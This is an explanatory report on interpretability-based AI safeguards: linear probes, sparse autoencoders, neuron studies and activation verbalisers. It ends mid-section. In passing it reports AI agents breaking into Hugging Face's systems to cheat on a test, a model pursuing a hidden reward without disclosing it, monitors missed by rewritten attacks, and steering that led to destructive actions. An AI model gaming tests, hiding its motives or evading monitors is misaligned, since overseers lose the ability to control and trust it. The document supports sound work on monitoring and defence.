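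The probe they selected for further tests takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, with learned weights that favor informative tokens, and then uses the highest average. The harmless code can't dilute a harmful passage because most of it falls outside the ten-token window, and averaging reduces the effect of a single strange token. The table compares this probe with others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests. The overall error is a weighted average that also includes several tests not shown here.

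| Classifier | Harmless short coding prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running score | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
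| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The simple averaging probe missed nearly every long attack. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token across the whole prompt, also missed most of them. Anthropic's running-score method found almost all of them, but it also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Using the method as described in Anthropic's post would therefore have frustrated many programmers. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts but did nearly as well as the one trained on long prompts.

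The probe was also roughly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of it outperformed all the language models, but their results give that variant an overall error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash. The uncertainty is too large to rank the two reliably. A cascade that used the probe for clear cases and Flash for the roughly 8% of requests where the probe's output was least certain did better than either method alone.

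Unfamiliar inputs remained a problem for the selected probe, which missed 26% of multi-turn attacks (Flash missed 14%) and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to be harder to recognise (Flash missed 21%). Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

They write that Google has put probes against misuse, specifically cyberattacks, into the public versions of Gemini, and that their findings "informed" this step. This establishes production use, but the word "informed" doesn't establish whether the deployed probe is the one in the table. The error rates come from test sets, so those on real traffic could be higher or lower.

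### The Claude probes

Anthropic's first generation of these safeguards, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, used one language model to check prompts and another to check answers. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, this increased computation by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries.

The new system is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the second classifier's at 45%.

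Cunningham and colleagues had training labels only for whole conversations, but their probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout this paragraph, because it appears once with each label. The researchers therefore gave much more weight to the tokens that the probe already scored highest. This allows the probe to score the shared paragraph as harmless, and heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token would matter less.

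The resulting probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two language models, because the probe and the language model tended to make different mistakes and could correct some of each other's.

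Cunningham and colleagues tested the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. These figures come from what they call a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores live traffic without affecting what users receive. They also write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5". *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

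Not all of the improvement over the first generation came from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues built four systems and compared their costs with that of the first-generation design:

| System | Relative cost of the safeguard | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
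| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The version with the probe refused slightly more queries than the cascade without it, so the large fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% must have other causes. It had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but testers found too few to show that it was safer. They found one in 198,000 attempts, and at the other cascade's rate they would have found between one and two.

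The probe's clear benefit is lower cost. If the first-generation design adds 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, a cascade of two language models adds about 6.6%, and the cascade with the probe adds about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%. So without probes, Anthropic could probably have had a similarly strong safeguard for about 6% more computation. At Anthropic's scale that is a lot of money, and it could determine whether the company uses the safeguard on every model or only on the most dangerous ones. But the probe affects risk mainly through such decisions, and there is little public evidence about them.

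According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI also uses probes as a first check on its AI agents, and a language model then reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes. The company skips the probes for its frontier reinforcement learning runs and for internal use of its coding agent, where the language model checks all activity.

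### Why the labs adopted probes

Probes could solve a problem the labs already had. Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that its models would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could help with some stages of making such weapons. Both companies needed to check enormous numbers of requests, and every check with a language model cost money and used computing power that could have served customers.

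Probes also did well on Nanda's four tests for production use. They added almost nothing to the running cost, and because they only read the model's activations, they did not affect its abilities. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues argue for keeping a classifier separate from the main model because training the model itself to detect misuse could harm its other abilities, make the safeguard harder to update and complicate an already complex training process.

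Implementation was the hardest of the four, although the labs already had systems that could block a request when a classifier flagged it. The software that runs the model has to make the activations available, and the probe has to keep up as the model writes. Anthropic's probe uses a running score in production because this requires storing only one number between tokens, while the 16-token average used in training would require storing 16. Kramár and colleagues found a way to update an attention probe during generation with little compute, which would otherwise seem to require recalculating all its attention weights after every token.

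The acknowledgements and contribution lists show roughly who did this work. The Gemini paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements list 15 other people for their work on adding probes to Gemini's production systems. At Anthropic, three people were the core contributors to developing the probe, while 14 worked on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. Everyone on Anthropic's author list worked there. These counts are crude, since some people may have spent a week on the project and others a year, but they fit Shah's view that implementing ideas is harder for a lab than finding them.

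Outsiders did contribute methods and testing. The idea of probing came from academic research, and Google's selected probe uses averages over short windows, which came from a 2025 paper by McKenzie and colleagues, who worked outside the frontier labs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that their training method is closely related to one from the same paper. Anthropic thanks the security company HackerOne, the British and American governments' AI institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI for their part in testing its safeguards by trying to break them.

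It is less clear that the labs needed the more recent outside research. Kramár and colleagues also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an ordinary attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. As far as the researchers report, it had no hint from their own solution, but it arrived at similar probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens. Its best design had an overall error of 2.53%, against 2.64% for the selected probe. If an automated search can find a solution like this, the company's own researchers would probably have found one soon without McKenzie and colleagues, though the outside work may have saved them some months.

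Much later work relied on the 2016 research, but a linear probe is just a standard classifier applied to activations, so someone else would very likely have tried it in the following decade. The labs also learned from each other. Google tested Anthropic's running-score probe, found that it raised too many false alarms, and published a better design that Anthropic or anyone else can use.

### Probes for open-weight models

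Firms that run open-weight models also have access to the activations, and some already use probes. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information in text passing through AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The probes used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations, and they performed about as well as a language model but cost far less.

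In October 2026, Goodfire launched a monitoring product on Baseten, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers. This makes adoption easier because customers don't need staff who can extract activations or train probes. Demand for monitoring has also grown since AI agents started working for long periods without supervision. Goodfire points to a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on a test.

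The product's reported figures are for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Monitoring 1,500 sessions cost $51, against $233 for the alternative, which was presumably a language model that read every session. The saving is much smaller than the difference in computation between a probe and a language model, so most of the $51 probably pays for something other than running the probe. The monitor caught 94% of bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of safe ones.

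What these error rates mean for a customer depends on how common bad sessions are. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is bad, and a firm monitors 100,000 sessions:

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 8,691 | 91,209 |

The firm gets 8,785 alarms, and only 94 of them, about 1 in 93, are real. If an employee needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all will take more than 700 hours. If the monitor instead blocks every session it flags, it will interrupt about one in eleven innocent customers. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag about 0.09% of safe sessions while still catching 94% of bad ones.

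The same monitor is much more useful where bad behaviour is common, as it can be while a model is in training. If 10,000 of 100,000 sessions are bad, the monitor catches 9,400 of them and raises 7,830 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms are real.

The probe could also work well as the first stage of a cascade. Anthropic's probe passes 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, so flagging 8.7% is not unusual for a first stage. At the reported prices, monitoring 100,000 sessions with the probe costs $3,400, and checking the 8,785 flagged sessions with the more expensive method costs about $1,400. Checking all 100,000 with the expensive method would cost about $15,500. If the second stage caught 90% of the bad sessions it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, the firm would have about 85 real alarms and 87 false ones, which one person could check in a couple of days. The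 second stage might do worse than that, because the safe sessions that a probe wrongly flags may also be unusually hard for a language model to classify.

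## Sparse autoencoders and the open release of tools

A probe can detect only things that a developer has chosen in advance and collected examples of. Researchers hoped to escape this limit with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into recognisable parts that nobody has to name beforehand. Much of the field worked on them from late 2023 to early 2025. The companies involved published their methods and gave away trained autoencoders and code, so the case shows how far open release can take a technique.

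### How a sparse autoencoder works

The obvious parts of a model to study are its neurons, the units in certain layers that each produce a single number. Anthropic's researchers looked for alternatives because many neurons respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model with many more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

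A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate these patterns. Its encoder turns the list of activations, x, into a longer list, f, with one number for each pattern, or feature. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible:

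loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. The second part is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once to rebuild every activation, which would explain very little. Some newer versions penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their values.

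Suppose a model has only two activations, and an autoencoder has learned three features. The decoder represents French text as (1, 0), cooking as (0, 1) and legal contracts as (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's weights for these features are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and all the constants are zero. For a prompt with activations (3, 4), the encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU turns these into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and gets exactly (3, 4). There is no reconstruction error, so with λ at 0.1 the loss is just the sparsity penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

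The other two features could also have rebuilt the activations, with values of 3 for French and 4 for cooking, but the loss would have been 0.7, so training favours the explanation with contracts. If the prompt was really a French recipe, this explanation is wrong, but you can't tell that from the loss.

Real autoencoders are much larger. Google DeepMind trained some with about 131,000 features for a single layer of its Gemma 2 9B model, where each token has 3,584 activations. To find out what a feature means, researchers collect texts that activate it and have a language model describe what the texts have in common. They can test the description by having the model use it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other texts.

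Circuit tracing uses a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to features in later layers and to the answer, then draw the result as a graph. Using this method, Anthropic found that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin.

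Each graph covers the computation behind a single token, which is a serious limitation for models that reason at length before they answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform about 100 sequential steps for one token, but about 100,000 over 1,000 tokens of written reasoning. A graph of how the model produced its final answer may show only that it copied the answer from its written reasoning.

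### The open release

Frontier labs and outside researchers developed sparse autoencoders for language models at about the same time. Hoagy Cunningham and other outside researchers published a paper on them in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's. In 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling autoencoders to larger models and studying how they work.

In the summer of 2024, the company released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. It covers every layer of two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Training the collection took about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, an amount few university groups could have afforded. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

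Anthropic released code for circuit tracing on open-weight models in May 2025. Its own models remain closed, so outsiders can use the method but can't check what Anthropic reports about Claude.

Many of these tools are available through Neuronpedia, a website where people can search for features, strengthen or weaken them, and trace circuits without setting up the software and hardware themselves. The site hosts releases from OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire and a team at Fudan University, as well as from individuals. David Chanin contributed autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, and in May 2026 Adam Karvonen added one with about 65,000 features for Qwen3-32B. So one person can now produce tools that recently required a company, at least for one layer of a medium-sized model. The list of releases is evidence of how many people contribute tools, but not of how many use them or what they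 discover.

All of this depends on weights that people can download. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined what researchers do with such models. It reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models and found 258 that needed access to the weights. For comparison, it also looked at 137 papers that used closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3.

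They identified eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with the weights: continued pretraining, compression, combining models, other modifications and hardware testing. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly require the weights too, because companies give customers only limited ways to do either. Only prompting works equally well without the weights, and researchers using closed models did almost nothing else.

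Interpretability mostly falls under examining internals, which 27% of the 258 papers did. Nearly 90% of the papers had an author at a university and about half had one at a company, so open weights support a lot of academic work. But Miller and colleagues counted uses and didn't measure whether developers learned anything from the results. They also selected papers partly by citations, which favours methods that other researchers like. None of the eight model families came with its pretraining data, so their release did little for data attribution.

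### The comparison with linear probes

By 2025, some people doubted what autoencoders had achieved. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how results became less clear when researchers moved from very small models to real ones. Different teams reported different features for the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

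It was hard to judge how serious these problems were because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with. Researchers had mostly tried to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a different kind of test. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, autoencoders should help with some task that people already cared about.

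They chose to detect harmful requests partly because they expected autoencoders to do well at it. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, such as a difference in punctuation. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, a mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The test set had another 3,850 prompts from different datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. The researchers also made some prompts that only looked harmful. For example, a training prompt might quote a dangerous request and ask how many words it contained, while a test prompt might ask the model to repeat such a request in capital letters. All the probes read activations from Gemma 2 9B, and the best results came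 from layer 20.

The table shows each probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

| What the linear probe reads | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's activations | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Activations rebuilt by Gemma Scope | 0.998 | about 0.95 |
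| Activations rebuilt by autoencoders fine-tuned on chats | 0.998 | about 0.96 |

The probe ranked about one pair in a thousand incorrectly when it used the original activations and about one in twenty when it used Gemma Scope's reconstruction. The autoencoder had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent.

Probes that used the features directly also did worse than the ordinary probe. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, and it did well on familiar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

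Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why sparse autoencoders hadn't beaten a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. Harmful intent may be too complicated to express with a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have failed to learn the right ones. In hindsight, they weren't sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat the probe. They considered their result too weak to justify changing research direction by itself, but other groups had found similar problems with detecting deception, removing dangerous knowledge and steering a model's behaviour.

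Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had run a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* and found that probes built on autoencoders didn't consistently beat simpler methods, even under difficult conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that although they "really wanted SAEs to win", promising results repeatedly disappeared once they worked hard to find a strong alternative. This fits Shah's complaint that academic researchers neglect simple methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* also notes that there were surprisingly few published negative results on practical tasks. Some people had probably found such results earlier without writing them up.

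The Google DeepMind researchers did find one good use for autoencoders, which was spotting flaws in a dataset. While checking which features best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they noticed one for question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks instead of harm. They fixed this and similar problems before the main test, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to autoencoders because the linear probe also benefited. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

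The team then made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had probably invested too much in them. The test also drew attention to linear probes, which worked surprisingly well to Smith and colleagues, who expected developers to find many uses for them as monitors that need little compute. János Kramár, a member of the team, became lead author on the paper about probes for Gemini. The negative result may therefore have helped probes reach production, although Google DeepMind could also have learned from Anthropic's work on them.

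### The pragmatic turn

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how a model works and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, choose a task on today's models that resembles it, and use that task to judge their methods. They try simple methods first, including simply reading the model's output.

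Getting a method into production can be one of these tasks. The team would like to see work that real users, or at least people outside interpretability, choose to adopt. It thinks this gives researchers valuable feedback even when it is unclear exactly how the work will help with more advanced AI. But the feedback is informative only if the users are trying to judge whether the method is worthwhile. A manager who adopts interpretability because it looks impressive provides very little useful feedback. The Gemini probes are fairly strong evidence by this standard, because the researchers compared them with a language model that did the same job.

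Critics of the change objected that people who plan for applications miss important discoveries. Nobody could have listed the uses of Newton's mechanics before he worked it out, and a researcher who needs to show results within weeks will rarely attempt something comparable.

The team accepts some of this and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended research. But it thinks many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so an additional person should usually do something more practical. The history of autoencoders is consistent with the critics' view, because much of the effort went into improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, which produced neither a useful tool nor much new understanding. Smith and colleagues recommended that future research on autoencoders concentrate on why they fail.

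Autoencoders also seem better at suggesting explanations than at detecting what is already known. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples, an autoencoder can point researchers to a possibility that nobody thought to label. Google DeepMind's team would like researchers to improve autoencoders and data attribution, among other methods, for this purpose. Autoencoders have also helped researchers find a hidden goal that others had deliberately trained into a model.

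Outsiders can even use open sparse autoencoders to study closed models. In one example the team cites, researchers took responses that several frontier models had written to the same prompts, ran them through an open model, and used an autoencoder to see which features differed. They found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. They didn't need Grok's weights because they ran the autoencoder on the open model's activations. This method can't show why Grok behaves as it does, but it lets people with free tools learn something about a company's product.

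### The return to neurons

The case for autoencoders started from the idea that individual neurons were too confusing to study, and a good deal of evidence supported this. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2020 study in which neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. In 2026, several groups re-examined individual neurons and came to a more favourable view of studying them.

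*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) reported that explanations based on neurons could be as sparse as those based on autoencoders. The researchers used this result to trace circuits directly through a model's neurons, without first training an extra network.

In October, Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which Nick Cammarata made a broader claim. Cammarata had helped make the original case that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

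Much of the apparent improvement since earlier studies may come from better tools. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since examined a random sample of 500 neurons and found that about 70% had one main meaning. Both results are for the same model, so the difference must come from the tools, the people or the definition of success.

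According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the essay's definition was too generous about what counts as a single meaning and called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda also worries that people may understand some of what each neuron does but not the complete picture. Neurons that seem harmless individually could do something dangerous in combination.

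In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic took a different approach, examining what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. Both times, it made the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

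Even if most neurons are interpretable, there may be too many for anyone to examine. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse. One of its tests kept only about 8% of the relevant neurons active on each token, with little effect on the model's predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), extended this test to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many on each token. So single neurons could become easier to explain in larger models while a full explanation of an answer becomes much longer.

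The practical results are fairly similar to those for autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A company with thousands of labelled attacks would therefore do better with a trained classifier. Neurons should be most useful when labels don't exist yet, such as when a new kind of misuse has just appeared.

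Some of the work on autoencoders remains useful despite these findings, since Arora and colleagues could adapt circuit tracing to neurons, and automated descriptions work for both. But the field used a lot of computing power to replace neurons without regularly checking whether the replacements were easier to interpret. If neurons do the same job, researchers can start as soon as a developer releases a model's weights, and large collections of autoencoders such as Gemma Scope become less necessary.

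### Whether closer contact would have helped

Open release helped train researchers whom labs later hired. Hoagy Cunningham, who published the early autoencoder paper from outside the labs, was later first author on Anthropic's papers about its production probes. Joshua Engels, second author on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, was later second author on the paper about the Gemini probes. Both might have joined a lab anyway, but their experience with open models was directly relevant to their work there.

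The open release also helped people correct mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues could test Google DeepMind's autoencoders because the company had published them, and Neuronpedia hosts the features from AxBench, which found that simple methods outperform autoencoders at steering. But free tools probably also attracted people to the method. A student who could download 400 trained autoencoders had a good reason to choose a project that used them, so the release may have increased the overinvestment in autoencoders that it later helped reveal.

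Sparse autoencoders had much less success in production than probes. The clearest example of their use there is Goodfire's system for Rakuten, which runs open models. The frontier labs' best-documented safeguards instead use probes on ordinary activations.

Many of the leading autoencoder researchers already worked for developers, so working more closely with developers from the start may not have helped much. Google DeepMind's own team published its negative results about 17 months after Anthropic's first paper. The team now thinks it would have learned much faster in 2024 if it had tested autoencoders on practical tasks. This didn't require a frontier model. The eventual test used a 9-billion-parameter open model and a few thousand prompts, so an outside group could have run it within weeks of Gemma Scope's release.

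A lab's safeguards engineers would probably have been more useful contacts than its interpretability researchers. An engineer who has to block dangerous requests would want to know early on whether a linear probe could do the same job as a sparse autoencoder with less compute. One test might not have settled this. Anthropic's researchers compared the two methods on biological misuse and found a slight advantage for autoencoders, which made it easier to combine evidence from across a long prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that a probe with an attention mechanism could often combine such evidence just as well.

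## Activation verbalisers in the assessment of Claude models

An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, breaks activations into features that someone still has to interpret. Anthropic used a verbaliser to assess Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two months after a MATS fellow and ten co-authors published a closely related method. Four of the co-authors already worked at Anthropic, so the short gap is weak evidence that outside research can reach a frontier lab this quickly.

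### How a model learns to read activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. Suppose the model under study reads a film review. The researchers record its activations at a middle layer. They then give the oracle, which starts as a copy of the same model, a prompt with a question, such as whether the review is positive, and a placeholder for each token whose activations they recorded. After the oracle's second layer, they add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at each placeholder:

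h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own list of activations, v is the recorded list, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths (the square root of the sum of the squares). The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that the recorded activations are neither too weak nor too strong, and adds it to h. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9).

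The oracle never receives the review itself. It learns to use the added numbers by training on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone to use. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. The researchers know the right answers because they have the original texts.

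Reporting something that the text doesn't contain is harder for an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 models that hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four tasks involving hidden knowledge or behaviour, it matched or beat the best alternative, including methods that only question the model. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end chip, so outsiders can easily train oracles for open-weight models.

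The oracles also made many wrong guesses, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. Another problem, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. If an oracle reports that a model has recognised a safety test, the oracle may have recognised the test from the reconstructed text, even if the model did not. The secret-word task avoids this problem because the word isn't in the text.

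### Natural Language Autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know, and nobody knows what a model privately makes of a safety test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by training two models together. A verbaliser reads the activations for one token and writes a description. A reconstructor then receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Their score is

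score = 1 − reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average

If the reconstruction error is 0.1, and always guessing the average activations would give an error of 0.4, the score is 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the lists. This usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions and is rewarded for how accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the activations from them. The reconstructor continues to train on the same descriptions. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

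A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the verbaliser's score rose while it produced garbled text. The first stage prevents this, but it also teaches the verbaliser to imitate another model's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

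The method takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours. The finished verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so a complete reading of a 10,000-token conversation would require it to write five million tokens. A developer can do this for a few suspicious conversations but not for all its traffic, which it can check with a probe.

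### Fluent but false descriptions

A verbaliser is a language model, so its descriptions read well even when they are wrong. One description of a couplet about a man and a carrot included the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the prompt.

Errors about the text are fairly easy to study because researchers can compare the description with the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from many descriptions and check them. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details. For a passage on Korean history, a description might get the dynasty right but name a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

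The researchers also deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge any single claim. More worryingly, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, when it should have fallen if the reconstruction score strongly favoured the truth.

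Claims about what a model believes or intends are much harder to check. One test is to edit a description and see whether the edit changes the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish the carrot couplet, the verbaliser described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

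Another experiment gives better evidence. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but hidden instructions indicated it would be rewarded for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't tell the model to choose odd numbers, so the description probably captured something that influenced its choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

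### From the first paper to Claude Mythos Preview

The first documented use of an activation verbaliser in a release assessment is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic called the tool an activation oracle, but it wrote free descriptions instead of answering questions. Anthropic renamed it an activation verbaliser in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview to distinguish the tool's training method, which doesn't need known answers, from that of Karvonen and colleagues.

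| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt propose a similar design, the "Consistency Lens" |
| December 2025 | Karvonen and colleagues publish their paper |
| February 2026 | Anthropic reports results from its own version in the system card for Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic makes an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic publishes the system card for Mythos Preview |
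| 7 May 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues publish the full method |

Both cards also use sparse autoencoders and steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activations or subtracts one. Surprisingly, steering an early version of Mythos Preview towards calm and relaxation made it more likely to take destructive actions, apparently because it deliberated less beforehand.

### What the descriptions added

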